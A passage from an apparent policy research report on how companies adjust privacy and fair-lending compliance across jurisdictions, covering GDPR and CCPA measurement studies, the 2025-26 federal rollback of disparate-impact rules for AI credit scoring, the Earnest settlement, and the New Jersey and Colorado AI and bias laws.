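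The two studies' numbers differ less than their conclusions. In Frankenreiter's hand-coded sample, 92 of 150 policies, or 61 percent, did not favor Europeans either, but many of those sites promised little to anyone. A single policy for Europe and the United States may give Americans European rights, give nobody many rights, or reserve some rights for Europeans, as Pinterest's did. So the 75 percent figure doesn't mean that three quarters of firms gave Americans GDPR protection.

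The importance of a European office fits both explanations. An office can make it more expensive for a firm to separate its practices by place, and it also brings in staff who take the law seriously. Similarly, after a federal withdrawal, a lender whose compliance officers still work on a strict state's rules every day may keep its bias tests longer than a lender that hires an outside firm to handle that state.

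### Tracking the same sites from different countries

Crawls from several countries show more variation by place than the policy texts do. *Global Web, Local Privacy?* (2026) visited 525 globally popular sites from ten countries. Visitors from Germany and Spain encountered 50.5 percent fewer connections to tracking companies than visitors from the other countries. Help Net Security's *GDPR works, but only where someone enforces it* reports averages of 4.2 connections per site in Germany, 5.3 in Spain and 11.7 in California.

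About 28 percent of the sites showed cookie banners in every country, and roughly as many showed them in none. Most of the others showed them mainly to Europeans. The researchers call this a "Brussels shield," because the law protects people in Europe without changing what people elsewhere get.

A banner can also do different things in different places. On 36 of the sites, ignoring the banner instead of accepting tracking reduced tracker connections by 48.5 percent in Germany but by only 21.1 percent in California, where sites may track people until they object. *RegTrack* (2026) found a similar difference on sites with no visible banner, which contacted 8 to 10 advertising and tracking domains when the visitor was in the EU and 37 to 58 when the visitor was elsewhere.

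The ten-country study attributes much of the difference to enforcement. South Korea, like the EU, requires consent before tracking, but its regulators bring fewer cases. About 76 percent of the most popular Korean sites contacted a tracker, and only 1.8 percent showed a banner. This is good evidence that a strict law does little by itself, but weaker evidence that enforcement explains the difference, because the only two countries the researchers classed as high-enforcement, Germany and Spain, share the same EU law. A connection to a tracker shows only that a company could have collected data, not what it kept.

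### Who sees California's opt-out link

The CCPA requires many companies to put a "Do Not Sell My Personal Information" link on their homepage. The law lets a company show the link only to Californians by maintaining a separate homepage for them. Van Nortwick and Wilson (2022), in *Setting the Bar Low*, measured how many sites took that option.

The researchers started with the million most popular web domains and kept 497,870 working sites in English. In late 2020 they visited each site from Boston and from California at the same time, with both browsers reporting a Californian location. If only the visit from California received the link, the site was checking internet addresses. They also compared each page before and after its scripts ran, to catch sites that hid the link inside the visitor's browser.

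Of 12,222 sites with the link, 2,101 (17 percent) hid it from people who appeared to be outside California. Almost all of these were among the 100,000 most popular sites, which probably have the staff to build such a filter. The other 83 percent, including many sites that seemed too small for the law to cover, showed the link to everyone. The cost model would predict this, because a link costs almost nothing to show.

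A site that shows the link everywhere may not honor requests from everywhere, and most sites that apparently needed the link didn't have it. In the researchers' first crawl, in the summer of 2020, only 18 percent of the 9,998 sites with an estimated 50,000 or more Californian visitors had the link. Some of the rest may have been exempt. The researchers estimated visitors from a marketing firm's data and could not see whether a site sold information. *Measuring Compliance with the California Consumer Privacy Act Over Space and Time* (Tran, Mehrotra and colleagues, 2024) also found that a number of sites offered the link early and in every state studied, while many sites subject to the law offered no way to opt out.

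### Does the opt-out signal work?

Few people click an opt-out link on every site they visit, but a browser setting called Global Privacy Control can send each site a signal that the user objects to the sale or sharing of their data. Companies subject to the CCPA must obey this signal. California fined the cosmetics chain Sephora $1.2 million in 2022 for ignoring it, and later reached a $2.75 million settlement with Disney over opt-out failures.

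*Websites' Global Privacy Control Compliance at Scale and over Time* (2025) examined 11,708 sites. About a third of the sites that appeared to sell or share data used at least one of four standard codes that tell advertisers whether a user has opted out. In December 2023, 44 percent of the sites with such codes (1,411 of 3,226) set all of them correctly after receiving the Global Privacy Control signal.

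A correct code helps only if advertisers receive it and act on it. Aziz and Wilson (2026), in *One String to Rule Them All*, tested whether this happens. In late 2025 they visited 7,896 popular sites from California four times. They made the first visit without opting out. In the other three, they opted out by sending the browser signal, using the sites' own consent tools, or inserting the correct opt-out codes into every page themselves. They counted only companies that websites had publicly listed as authorized to sell their advertising space, which excludes most of the service providers that may lawfully receive data after an opt-out.

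Aziz and Wilson found that 82.7 percent of the advertisers never received either of the industry's two main opt-out codes. Opting out by any method, including codes the researchers inserted themselves, only slightly reduced the loading of advertising material and tracking pixels, the invisible images that report a visit. The failure therefore lies partly with advertisers, not just with websites that lose the signal. An advertiser can show an ad without selling personal data, so these results do not prove that every site broke the law. But Aziz and Wilson also cite an earlier study by Liu and colleagues, which found that advertisers in most cases bid about the same to reach Californians who had opted out as those who had not.

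An audit by the privacy company webXray had similar results. According to PPC Land's *Audit finds Google, Meta and Microsoft set ad cookies* (2026), 55 percent of more than 7,000 popular sites set advertising cookies in March 2026 despite the opt-out signal, and the potential penalties came to $5.8 billion. Pixel Envy's *WebXRay Audit Finds Opt-Out Tracking Requests Are Not Honoured* notes that webXray sells its tool to lawyers looking for privacy violations, which gives it an interest in finding many. The head of California's privacy agency would not comment to CalMatters (2026) on the specific findings but welcomed the attention to opt-out rights.

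*Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes compliance with the signal as improving steadily but slowly. California will require every browser to offer it from 2027. Alston & Bird (2026) reports that the state's privacy agency voted in August 2026 to advance new rules on such signals.

These results matter for measuring a withdrawal because, if half the firms ignore a rule while it is in force, its repeal can change the conduct of only the other half. Researchers who assumed full compliance before the repeal would wrongly attribute existing violations to it.

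### Why policies spread further than practices

The policy studies find more uniformity than the crawls, largely because they measure practices with different costs. A right to have data deleted costs a company little until someone uses it, and few people do. A company that has built the deletion system for Europeans can offer it to Americans cheaply. But a site that applied European tracking defaults to Americans would lose revenue on each visitor. The cost model predicts that firms will extend the deletion right and keep the tracking, and many did.

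A firm that makes one promise to everyone and then treats people differently takes a legal risk. In April 2018 Facebook told all its users that it would use facial recognition only if they turned it on. This was true for Europeans, but the feature was already on for many Americans. Frankenreiter reports that this discrepancy was part of the misconduct alleged in the FTC case that Facebook settled for $5 billion in 2019.

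Firms with several privacy duties in one country also tend to write a separate text for each. *Layered, Overlapping, and Inconsistent* (2025) studied about 2,000 American banks, which must give customers a standard notice under federal financial law and may need another for California. Nearly half had more than one policy. Some said in the federal notice that they did not share data with outside companies but disclosed such sharing elsewhere. Only 64 banks' sites honored Global Privacy Control, although California's law exempts much of the data that banks hold. If federal law stopped requiring its notice, a bank with separate documents could delete that notice and leave the others unchanged.

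A lender can easily limit a notice about automated decisions to Colorado applicants, but training a second version of a model costs far more. The privacy studies are therefore a good guide to how firms will handle notices and opt-outs, but they probably overstate how often firms will use different models in different places.

### Microsoft and Facebook in 2018

In May 2018 Microsoft announced that it would give its consumer customers worldwide the main GDPR rights, including the rights to see, correct, delete and move their personal data. In November 2019 it said it would extend the core rights of California's privacy law to customers throughout the United States. It reported that more people had used its privacy tools in the United States than in any other country.

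Until 2018, Facebook users outside the United States and Canada had agreements with the company's Irish subsidiary. The GDPR applies to data handled through a company's establishment in the EU, even if the user lives elsewhere, so it could have covered people in Brazil or India. Just before the law took effect, Facebook moved about 1.5 billion users in Africa, Asia, Latin America and other regions to agreements with its American company. It said it was offering the same privacy protections and settings everywhere.

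Facebook's users may have noticed no difference on their screens, but they lost a claim under European law, including the ability to complain to a European regulator if Facebook broke its promise. Microsoft's American customers did not gain such a claim, although the FTC could act against Microsoft for deception if it broke its own promise. Both companies offered rights that the law did not require and that they could later reduce. The main difference is that Facebook also removed a legal obligation it would otherwise have had.

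Their businesses help explain the choices. Facebook earned nearly all its revenue from advertising based on personal data, while Microsoft earned most of its from software and cloud services, which it sold to companies that needed help complying with the GDPR. But LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, moved its non-European users from an Irish to an American contract in the same month that Microsoft made its announcement. webXray also found advertising cookies from Microsoft, among other companies, after users had opted out, though this finding concerns Microsoft's advertising on other companies' sites, not the rights of its own account holders.

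### Settling in Ireland

Google, Meta, Apple, Microsoft and TikTok all have their main European base in Ireland, a country of about five million people, so its Data Protection Commission leads most of the largest GDPR cases. Critics say the companies are forum-shopping and the commission is slow and lenient because Ireland depends on their jobs and taxes.

The best evidence that the Irish regulator was lenient comes from cases in which other European regulators overruled it. In the 2021 WhatsApp case, Ireland proposed a fine of up to €50 million. The joint board of European regulators required a higher one, and the final fine was €225 million. In 2022 Ireland proposed ordering Meta to stop sending European data to the United States, without fining it. The board required a fine, and in 2023 Ireland fined Meta a record €1.2 billion.

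Defenders of Ireland's privacy regulator reply that the companies did not choose Ireland because of it. Apple arrived in 1980, Microsoft in 1985, Google in the early 2000s and Facebook in 2008, all before the GDPR gave a lead regulator its present role. Ireland offered a 12.5 percent corporate tax rate, English-speaking staff and access to the EU market. The defenders add that the regulator has since imposed several of the largest privacy fines in Europe.

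The reply is convincing about why companies first came, but it does not answer the complaint about what happened afterward. A firm can choose a location for tax reasons and still benefit from its regulator. Google seems to have thought that benefit was worth some effort. In January 2019 the French regulator fined Google €50 million, after deciding that Google's Irish office did not qualify as its main base because it lacked the power to make decisions about the data at issue. That month Google made its Irish company responsible for European users' data, so the Irish regulator took the lead in later cases.

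### The repeal of the broadband privacy rules

In October 2016 the FCC, the federal communications regulator, adopted privacy rules for internet providers, which can see much of what their customers do online. Providers would have needed customers' permission before using or sharing sensitive information, including browsing history, for purposes such as advertising. In March 2017 Congress voted to repeal the rules, 50 to 48 in the Senate and 215 to 205 in the House, and President Trump signed the repeal on April 3. Congress used the Congressional Review Act, which bars an agency from issuing a substantially similar rule after a repeal unless Congress authorizes it.

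The requirement to ask permission had not yet taken effect, so providers did not have to dismantle a system already in use. They still had a general duty under the Communications Act to protect customer information. In June 2018, after the FCC reclassified broadband, the FTC regained its power to act against providers' unfair or deceptive conduct.

In January 2017, while lobbying against the rules, the large providers published voluntary principles on notice, choice and data security. Days before Trump signed the repeal, Comcast, AT&T and Verizon said publicly that they did not sell their customers' individual browsing histories. Comcast added that it had not done so before the rules either. The pledges were therefore mostly promises to continue an existing practice, and they covered the sale of individual records but not the use of browsing data to target advertising.

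Several states considered replacing the federal rules. A California bill to do so failed in 2017, and legislators reused it the next year for the much broader CCPA. Maine passed a law in 2019 that requires providers to get permission before using, selling or sharing customers' personal information, including browsing history. It also forbids charging customers more if they refuse. The law covers only customers located and billed in Maine, so a national provider can follow it in Maine alone.

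Industry groups sued in February 2020, arguing among other things that the law conflicted with Congress's repeal. That July a federal judge rejected the argument that the repeal preempted the state law, and the groups dropped the case in 2022. The providers had promised to protect privacy, but through their trade groups they fought a state law that would make a stronger version of that promise binding.

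The FTC had begun examining providers' practices in 2019, and in October 2021 its staff reported on six providers, including AT&T, Verizon, Comcast and T-Mobile. Several had promised not to sell personal data but let others use, transfer and profit from it, and put the details in the fine print. Some combined browsing data with information from their other products to target advertising. Some grouped customers by sensitive traits such as race and sexual orientation. Many offered privacy choices that were hard to find or that steered people toward sharing more.

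The FTC had no period under the 2016 rules to compare with, and its report did not compare Maine's customers with those in other states, so the report cannot show how much more data the providers used because of the repeal. It does show that they could keep their narrow promise about selling browsing histories while doing much of what the repealed rules would have required permission for.

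## Fair lending since 2025: a case report

Between April 2025 and July 2026 the US government stopped treating unintended bias as a violation of federal credit law. Federal housing law and many state laws still forbid it. Lenders that score applicants with AI are therefore free of one layer of the existing rules against such bias but still subject to others. Their behavior since then is the closest current test of how firms that use AI respond when one layer of rules is withdrawn.

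The duty is disparate-impact liability, which could make even a minimum loan size unlawful if it shut out buyers in minority neighborhoods. Under the old federal test, a lender had a defense if the practice met a legitimate business need and no less harmful practice would have met that need equally well. Lenders with scoring models therefore had reason to compare results across groups, find the inputs behind any gap, and look for a version that predicted default just as well with a smaller gap.

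### The federal withdrawal

On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to end disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible." Bank supervisors acted first, with the OCC announcing in July that its examiners would no longer consider disparate impact and the FDIC following in August. Both removed the subject from their examination manuals. *AI, Executive Order Raise New Questions for Fair Lending Compliance* (Alix, 2025) reports that the Federal Reserve had not made a similar announcement by early September.

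Examinations had been an important source of pressure. Leslie Sowers, a lawyer at Husch Blackwell, told Alix that in the Biden years examiners regularly asked banks whether they tested the results of AI underwriting models, and strongly recommended testing to those that did not. The law did not change when examiners pulled back. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, had contained an "effects test" since 1977, so for about a year national banks had a duty that their examiners did not check.

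The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes Regulation B, proposed in November 2025 to remove the effects test. After receiving about 64,500 comments, it published the rule as proposed on April 22, 2026. The rule took effect on July 21, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. Regulation B now states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act "does not provide that the 'effects test' applies." Intentional discrimination remains illegal, including the deliberate use of a neutral factor as a stand-in for race, and lenders must still give rejected applicants specific reasons.

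The bureau also narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying for credit. The ban now covers only statements that convey an intention to discriminate, not practices such as where a bank puts its branches. In addition, the bureau restricted special purpose credit programs, which lenders design for groups with poor access to credit.

### The lawsuits against the credit rule

The National Fair Housing Alliance and other housing groups sued in Washington in May 2026. NMP's *Housing Groups Sue To Block CFPB's ECOA Overhaul* quotes their complaint that the bureau relied on "conclusory assertions and speculation, not evidence." The groups also argue that the bureau's acting director, Russell Vought, holds the post unlawfully. On October 29 the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed a second suit in federal court in Massachusetts. The National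 Consumer Law Center, one of the groups representing them, announced it in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026). Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* described the first case as still under way.

The Supreme Court has never decided whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers disparate impact. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) argues that the act lacks the wording about effects found in the statutes under which the Court has allowed such claims. When the Federal Reserve wrote the 1977 test, it relied on congressional reports from 1975 and 1976 that endorsed looking at the effects of a lender's practices. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* replies that federal agencies jointly accepted the test in 1994 and that Congress has amended the act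 several times without removing it. Elena Grigera Babinecz, a former fair-lending official at the bureau, told American Banker in *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* that she thinks the bureau has a strong argument before the present Supreme Court, which gives most weight to a statute's text.

A lender's look-back risk depends heavily on whether the bureau has read the act correctly. If it has, a later administration cannot restore the duty without Congress. If it has not, rejected applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the act today, because courts now interpret statutes themselves instead of deferring to agencies.

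Under the act's five-year limitation period, an administration that took office in January 2029 could pursue lending decisions back to January 2024. The act also protects lenders that rely in good faith on an official rule, even if a court later strikes the rule down. A lender could raise that defense for decisions made after July 21, 2026, but it offers little help with earlier ones. A bank that stopped testing when its examiners lost interest in the summer of 2025 therefore took more federal risk than one that waited a year for the rule before stopping.

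The housing groups did not ask the court to suspend the rule while the case proceeds. NCLC suggests the suit may weaken the rule's effects anyway, as lenders wait for a decision before changing their practices. The theory of waiting also predicts that lenders will hold off if their testing programs would be expensive to rebuild.

### What still applies

| Law | Credit covered | Unintended bias |
|---|---|---|
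| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | All consumer and business credit | The 2026 rule excludes it; two lawsuits challenge the rule |
| Fair Housing Act | Home purchase, refinancing, home-equity and home-improvement loans | Covered, under a 2015 Supreme Court decision |
| New Jersey's rule of December 2025 | Home loans | Covered, with detailed standards |
| Massachusetts consumer protection act | Consumer credit in general | Covered, in the attorney general's view |
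| New York's fair lending law | Credit in general | May be unlawful, in the state financial regulator's view |

The Fair Housing Act is the most important remaining federal layer. In *Texas Department of Housing v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), the Supreme Court confirmed that it covers disparate impact, though a plaintiff must tie the disparity to a specific policy. The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) proposed in January 2026 to repeal its disparate-impact regulation, but the repeal would not overturn the Court's decision. The act covers only housing. Applicants for credit cards, car loans or student loans who are harmed by a neutral scoring rule now depend mainly on state law.

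NCLC finds that every state except Mississippi has a statute on credit discrimination. Not all of these statutes cover unintended bias. NCLC lists California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among the states with strong laws, and Maryland strengthened its fair housing law in May 2026. State courts interpret their own states' statutes, so the bureau's reading of the federal act should carry little weight with them.

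Private plaintiffs can also sue under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws, but rejected applicants rarely know how a model treated other people. Nonprofit fair housing groups investigate on their behalf, and HUD had planned to defund more than 100 of these groups. A federal judge blocked the plan on August 26, 2026, according to the National Fair Housing Alliance's statement *Fair Housing Groups Nationwide Will Stay Open After Federal Court Ruling* (2026). Without those groups, people could still have sued, but the main source of cases would have shrunk.

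### How Massachusetts reached an AI model

On July 10, 2025, the student lender Earnest Operations agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million. The OCC changed its examinations the same month. Attorney General Andrea Joy Campbell had advised in April 2024 that existing state law applied to AI (*AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, 2025), and her office did not need an AI statute to bring the case.

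The settlement, the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, sets out the state's allegations, all of which Earnest denies. Earnest's model for refinancing student loans gave each applicant a score, and a higher score brought a better interest rate. One input was the "cohort default rate," the average loan default rate among people who had attended the applicant's school. Two applicants with the same income and credit record could get different scores because of how other students at their schools had repaid. The state alleged that this input penalized Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones.

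Earnest's staff had picked the model's inputs and weights based on their own hypotheses about who would default, and until 2018 its underwriters could override the model. The state alleged that Earnest then designed a second model, for new student loans, at least partly to reproduce its refinancing decisions, which could have carried old biases into the new model. It also alleged that Earnest had never tested its models for disparate impact.

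The attorney general relied on Chapter 93A, a state law against unfair and deceptive business practices, in three ways. Her office treated a violation of the federal credit act as a violation of the state law. It also alleged that using the default-rate input was unfair in itself, regardless of federal law. Finally, it alleged that deploying untested models was unfair and deceptive, because customers reasonably expected a lender that advertised its technology to use it lawfully.

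The 2026 federal rule weakens the first argument wherever it depends on disparate impact. It does not affect the other two arguments or the state's complaint about rejection letters. Earnest's staff chose reasons for a rejection from a drop-down menu that did not always include the school-based inputs. The state alleged that when the true reason was missing, staff picked another, which Regulation B still forbids.

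*No AI Law No Problem*, an analysis by the law firm Hudson Cook, notes that the state examined early steps in Earnest's lending process. Earnest ran applicants through two automated screens before the main score, and one rejected anyone without at least a green card. Hudson Cook concludes that a lender needs compliant models at each stage, since any stage can determine who gets considered.

Earnest must now test its underwriting models every year and after events such as a new model or a credible employee complaint. It must also keep an inventory of its models, retain records of automated decisions for four years and report to the attorney general. The settlement defines a model as any algorithmic tool Earnest uses to underwrite loans, and doesn't limit the definition to tools used for Massachusetts customers. If Earnest uses one model nationally, applicants in states without such protection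 should benefit from the tests too.

The settlement is good evidence that a state can make a firm pay for conduct that ended years earlier. Earnest stopped using the default-rate input in its refinancing model in September 2017, nearly eight years before it paid. The settlement is weaker evidence about the law, because no judge decided whether failing to test a model violates Chapter 93A. Earnest told Alix that a reputable outside reviewer had found no evidence for the allegations.

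### Are lenders still testing?

Lawyers and consultants say that most banks are keeping their fair lending compliance programs. Richard Andreano of the law firm Ballard Spahr told Alix that banks were generally continuing as before, because some states will pursue them even if this administration does not, and "there will be another administration one day." Mark Wuchte of the advisory firm Baker Tilly expected some banks to test less rigorously and most to continue. After the bureau published its rule, American Banker reported that many lenders would keep their compliance programs because of the five-year limitation period.

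These statements fit the cost model but are weak evidence for it. Andreano and Wuchte work for firms that sell compliance advice, and the banks they know best are those that pay for it. A bank that has cut its testing has no reason to tell a reporter, and can keep its written policy while running fewer or cruder tests. The Alix interviews also date from September 2025, when the effects test was still in Regulation B. Above all, the advisers mostly base their predictions about banks on state enforcement and the next election. The cost model relies on the same reasoning, so their agreement with it adds little. None of them cites a survey or a count of banks that still test.

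The advisers also speak mainly about banks. The CFPB estimates that Regulation B covers about 12,000 banks and credit unions and 482,000 other creditors. Many of these other creditors are probably small businesses that use no scoring model, but some are online and mortgage lenders that the OCC and FDIC do not examine. Jesse Van Tol, who runs the National Community Reinvestment Coalition, an advocacy group, expects good lenders to continue as before and bad ones to see "a green light." If he is right, a report on what most lenders do would miss the harm caused by the bad ones.

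The bureau predicted that lenders "may not make any changes," because state and housing law still apply to them. It also listed savings from the rule, including the time lenders spend "creating, testing, validating, and auditing models" for disparate impact. A consumer group called the two claims inconsistent. The bureau answered that lenders may save on examinations in any case, and that other savings are possible but not certain. It estimated that adjusting policies and training would have a one-time cost of no more than about $5,600 to $9,600 per lender. That suggests a lender can stop testing at little cost, but the bureau had no data to estimate the yearly saving, which a lender would weigh against its legal risk.

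The bureau had better sources than it used. One commenter suggested its supervisory and enforcement records, but the bureau replied that the costs of one examination do not generalize to other lenders. OCC and FDIC examiners have stopped looking at disparate-impact testing, so those agencies' records from 2025 on will probably contain little about it. The withdrawal has therefore removed one of the best ways to learn about its effects.

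Some lenders keep commitments because a court requires it. Martinez (2026), in *Feds lose bid to terminate Lakeland Bank's Biden-era redlining deal*, reports that the federal government failed to end a settlement with Lakeland Bank over redlining, the practice of avoiding loans in minority neighborhoods. Opponents of ending the settlement argued that Provident Bank, which bought Lakeland in 2024, still had millions of dollars in mortgage subsidies to pay out. Because the subsidies are required by a court order, they are not evidence that the bank chose to keep its commitments.

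### Credit programs for underserved groups

The evidence is firmer that lenders are cutting back special purpose credit programs, because the new rule forbids many of them. For-profit lenders may no longer use race, color, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies. If a program uses another protected trait, such as age, the lender needs evidence that it would otherwise have denied each participant credit because of that trait. Critics told the bureau that no lender would document its own illegal discrimination.

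Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the mortgage companies that the federal government has controlled since 2008, ended the programs they sponsored before the rule came out. After it came out, the bureau withdrew its 2020 guidance on designing such programs as "now outdated," according to Law360's *CFPB Scraps 'Outdated' Credit Access Program Guidelines*.

These programs were small and recent. In 2023, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac bought about 15,000 loans made through them, or 0.8 percent of their purchases. A consumer group counted 57,282 such loans from 2022 to 2024, with $81.9 million in subsidies, or about $1,430 a loan. Wells Fargo set aside $150 million in 2022 to lower mortgage rates for Black customers. The bureau called this a small part of the bank's business, which included $38 billion of mortgages in 2024. But comparing a subsidy with the face value of loans understates how many borrowers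 it can help.

Lenders can keep part of a program by selecting customers by income or neighborhood, an option several asked the bureau to confirm, or by supporting programs run by nonprofits, whose rules have not changed. Loans made before July 21, 2026 keep their legal protection. Lenders asked for up to a year or more to wind programs down, partly because some programs were part of fair-lending settlements, but the bureau gave them 90 days.

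Lenders made these cutbacks in response to a new prohibition, so the cutbacks don't show what lenders do when a duty is removed. The programs were voluntary, and the rule that removed one federal duty also stopped some lenders from doing more than the law required.

### The suit against New Jersey

New Jersey moved in the opposite direction on December 15, 2025, when its Division on Civil Rights adopted a rule setting out how disparate-impact claims work under the state's Law Against Discrimination. Jaworski and Bernstein (2026) describe the rule as a response to the April 2025 federal order. The state law covers more traits than federal credit law does, including sexual orientation, disability and the source of the income a person uses to pay their mortgage (Holland & Knight, 2026). Lenders have no data on some of these traits, so they would find it hard to test for disparities based on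 them.

On September 3, 2026, the Mortgage Bankers Association, which has more than 2,000 members, sued in federal court to block New Jersey's disparate-impact rule. Its lawyers called the state's rules "the most expansive and aggressive disparate-impact regime in the nation" (Lee, 2026, *MBA files lawsuit to halt New Jersey's disparate-impact rules*). Lenders' trade groups had gained the federal change and were now contesting a state rule that still covered the same conduct.

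Romero (2026), in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*, reports the association's claim that the rule drops limits the Supreme Court set in 2015. The association argues that someone challenging a lender could use national or census figures instead of data on the lender's own applicants, and would not have to show that a gap is large or statistically meaningful. In housing cases, the lender would have to prove that no less discriminatory practice would have served its purpose. The association also says state officials consider credit checks and minimum income requirements open to challenge under the rule, and apply its section on automated decisions to lenders.

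The association argues from this that the safest course for a lender is to weigh race, which federal law forbids. Pacific Legal Foundation, the libertarian legal group that represents it free of charge, calls this a "double-bind." The complaint quotes a passage of the rule under which an interest in "increasing access for underrepresented or underserved members" of a protected group can justify a challenged practice. The association claims that the rule violates the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection and that federal law overrides the rule. No judge had ruled when the suit was reported in September.

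New Jersey's own account of the rule gives it part of an answer. The Division said that the disputed provision on advocacy groups' right to file complaints only clarified authority it already had, according to Mayer Brown (2026). The passage about underserved groups gives lenders a defense and does not require them to adopt any preference. Lenders had also operated for nearly fifty years under both a federal effects test and the federal ban on weighing race. A lender can usually satisfy both by changing a criterion for everyone, for example by dropping a school's default rate from the model it uses to score all applicants.

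The conflict is harder to dismiss for AI models. Lenders can now generate many versions of a model and choose the one with the smallest racial gap. The same formula applies to every applicant, but the lender chose it because of its effect on racial groups. Under the CFPB's new interpretation, a neutral factor that acts as a proxy is unlawful if a lender uses it "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging" people by a protected trait. A court could read that to cover the choice of model, in which case no single standard would satisfy both layers.

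The complaint is also weak evidence that some lenders test less than their advisers suggest. The association says every member that lends in New Jersey must now spend money checking whether its underwriting, pricing and servicing affect groups unevenly, and that some may need a separate New Jersey rulebook. If most mortgage lenders had kept full testing programs, the extra work should be modest, since the Fair Housing Act still gives them a reason to make similar checks. But the association must show that the rule harms its members in order to sue, so it has an incentive to stress the cost. New Jersey's standards may also require tests that lenders never ran.

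### What loan data could show by 2028

A 1975 law requires mortgage lenders to report data on individual applications, including the applicant's race and income and the outcome. The CFPB was citing the 2024 data in September 2025, so the data for 2027, the first full year under the new rule, should be public by about September 2028.

A good study would compare states with strict laws to states without them, and would also compare lenders by how much of their business was in strict states in 2024. The second comparison is needed because the results of a lender that uses one model nationwide would change everywhere or nowhere. In an invented example, suppose the gap in denial rates between Black and white applicants with similar incomes and loan sizes rises from 6 to 8 percentage points at lenders with little business in strict states, and from 6 to 6.5 points at lenders with a lot. The 1.5-point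 difference between those increases would suggest that state law had held some lenders back. If gaps at the same lender widened only outside the strict states, that would point to split compliance.

Three things could make the result misleading. The public data leave out credit scores, so a change in who applies could look like a change in how lenders treat applicants. The end of the special credit programs could widen the gaps even if every lender kept testing. A lender that stops testing may also keep its existing model for years, so nothing would change until it switched to a model it hadn't tested. The harm from the 2004 preemption order also took years to appear.

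Mortgages are also where the withdrawal matters least, because the Fair Housing Act still covers them. Unchanged gaps in mortgage lending would therefore be weak evidence about credit cards, car loans and student loans, where the federal change went further. Lenders generally may not ask those applicants about their race, so researchers have to estimate it from names and addresses. For those loans, the best evidence by 2028 may come from state investigations like the one into Earnest, which can obtain a lender's models and internal messages. Because investigators choose lenders they suspect of a problem, their cases will show what some lenders stopped doing but not how many lenders stopped.

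## AI laws in the states and the EU: how companies have responded

Companies' responses to state and EU AI laws have been more public than lenders' cuts to bias testing, which can go unseen. Suing over a law, endorsing it or signing a code leaves a dated record. It is harder to observe what companies do once a law applies, and in several cases their conduct didn't match their statements.

### xAI's suit against Colorado

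Colorado's 2024 law, SB 24-205, would have required companies that build or use AI for important decisions, such as those about jobs, loans and housing, to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, including unintended bias. Lawmakers had already postponed its start from February 1 to June 30, 2026, when xAI sued to block it on April 9.

xAI made four constitutional claims, as Jenner & Block sets out. It argued that the law interfered with free speech, regulated companies outside Colorado, was too vague to follow, and violated the guarantee of equal protection. The Justice Department joined the case on April 24 and concentrated on equal protection. It argued that the law forced developers to discriminate, because avoiding disparate impact would mean adjusting a model's outputs by race or sex. It also argued that the law permitted discrimination, by exempting systems used only to increase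 diversity or redress past discrimination. Mortgage lenders made much the same complaint about New Jersey's rule five months later.

No judge ruled on any of these arguments. xAI, the Justice Department and Colorado's own attorney general, Phil Weiser, jointly asked the court to suspend the case because the legislature might rewrite the law. A magistrate judge agreed on April 27. According to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026), the order barred penalties and investigations, including later ones, for conduct up to 14 days after a future ruling on xAI's request to block the law. Jenner & Block describes the state's commitment as covering xAI, while Bloomberg Government describes a halt for everyone.

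Governor Jared Polis signed a narrower replacement, SB 26-189, on May 14. *Colorado's AI Reset* (Priebe and Riley, 2026) attributes the law's content mainly to business pressure and the governor's working group, and the speed of its passage partly to the federal government. The dates support this account. The working group released its draft on March 17, after about six months of work and three weeks before xAI sued, but the bill then went from introduction to signature in two weeks. The lawsuit won xAI a pause, but the content of the new law owed more to two years of complaints from many companies and the governor.

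### What Colorado now requires

| | 2024 law, never in force | Replacement, from January 1, 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | Reasonable care to prevent it | No AI-specific duty; older discrimination law still applies |
| Internal checks | Risk management program and impact assessments | Neither |
| Developers' documents for business customers | Included evaluation methods, discrimination risks and steps to reduce them | Intended uses, types of training data, limitations and instructions for human review |
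| Disclosures to the attorney general | Required | Not required |
| Notice to the person affected | Before the decision, with detailed reasons after a bad outcome | Before the decision, with a plain description within 30 days of a bad outcome |
| Correction of data and human review | Yes | Yes, with limits |

The replacement also gives companies 60 days to fix an alleged violation before the attorney general can act, though that provision expires after three years. It is wider in one respect, because it drops the old exemption for businesses with fewer than 50 employees. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) objects that many industries likely to use automated decisions are exempt and that individuals cannot sue. EPIC also thinks the changes may have removed the basis for some or all of xAI's claims. McDermott, in *Colorado AI law in flux*, expected xAI and the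 Justice Department to challenge the new law too.

The change removes the part of Colorado's law that would have given a lender a reason to test its model for bias. Priebe and Riley, lawyers who sell compliance work, advise companies to keep their risk programs anyway because the programs may benefit them under other laws. There is no record of what companies did under the 2024 law because it never took effect.

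California's rules on automated decisions, issued under its privacy law, also take effect on January 1, 2027. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, compares them with Colorado's. California's rules cover a system only if it substantially replaces human judgment and the business is large enough or trades heavily in data. Colorado's cover any tool whose output is more than a trivial factor in the decision, whatever the size of the business. But California generally requires more of the companies it covers, which must let people opt out of the automated process or appeal to a person who can overturn the result.

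So neither state is stricter in every respect. A company can avoid California's rules by having a trained employee with real authority review each decision, but it must still give the notices Colorado requires. A single process for use everywhere would have to combine one state's broader coverage with the other's stronger rights, so a separate process for each state will often be cheaper.

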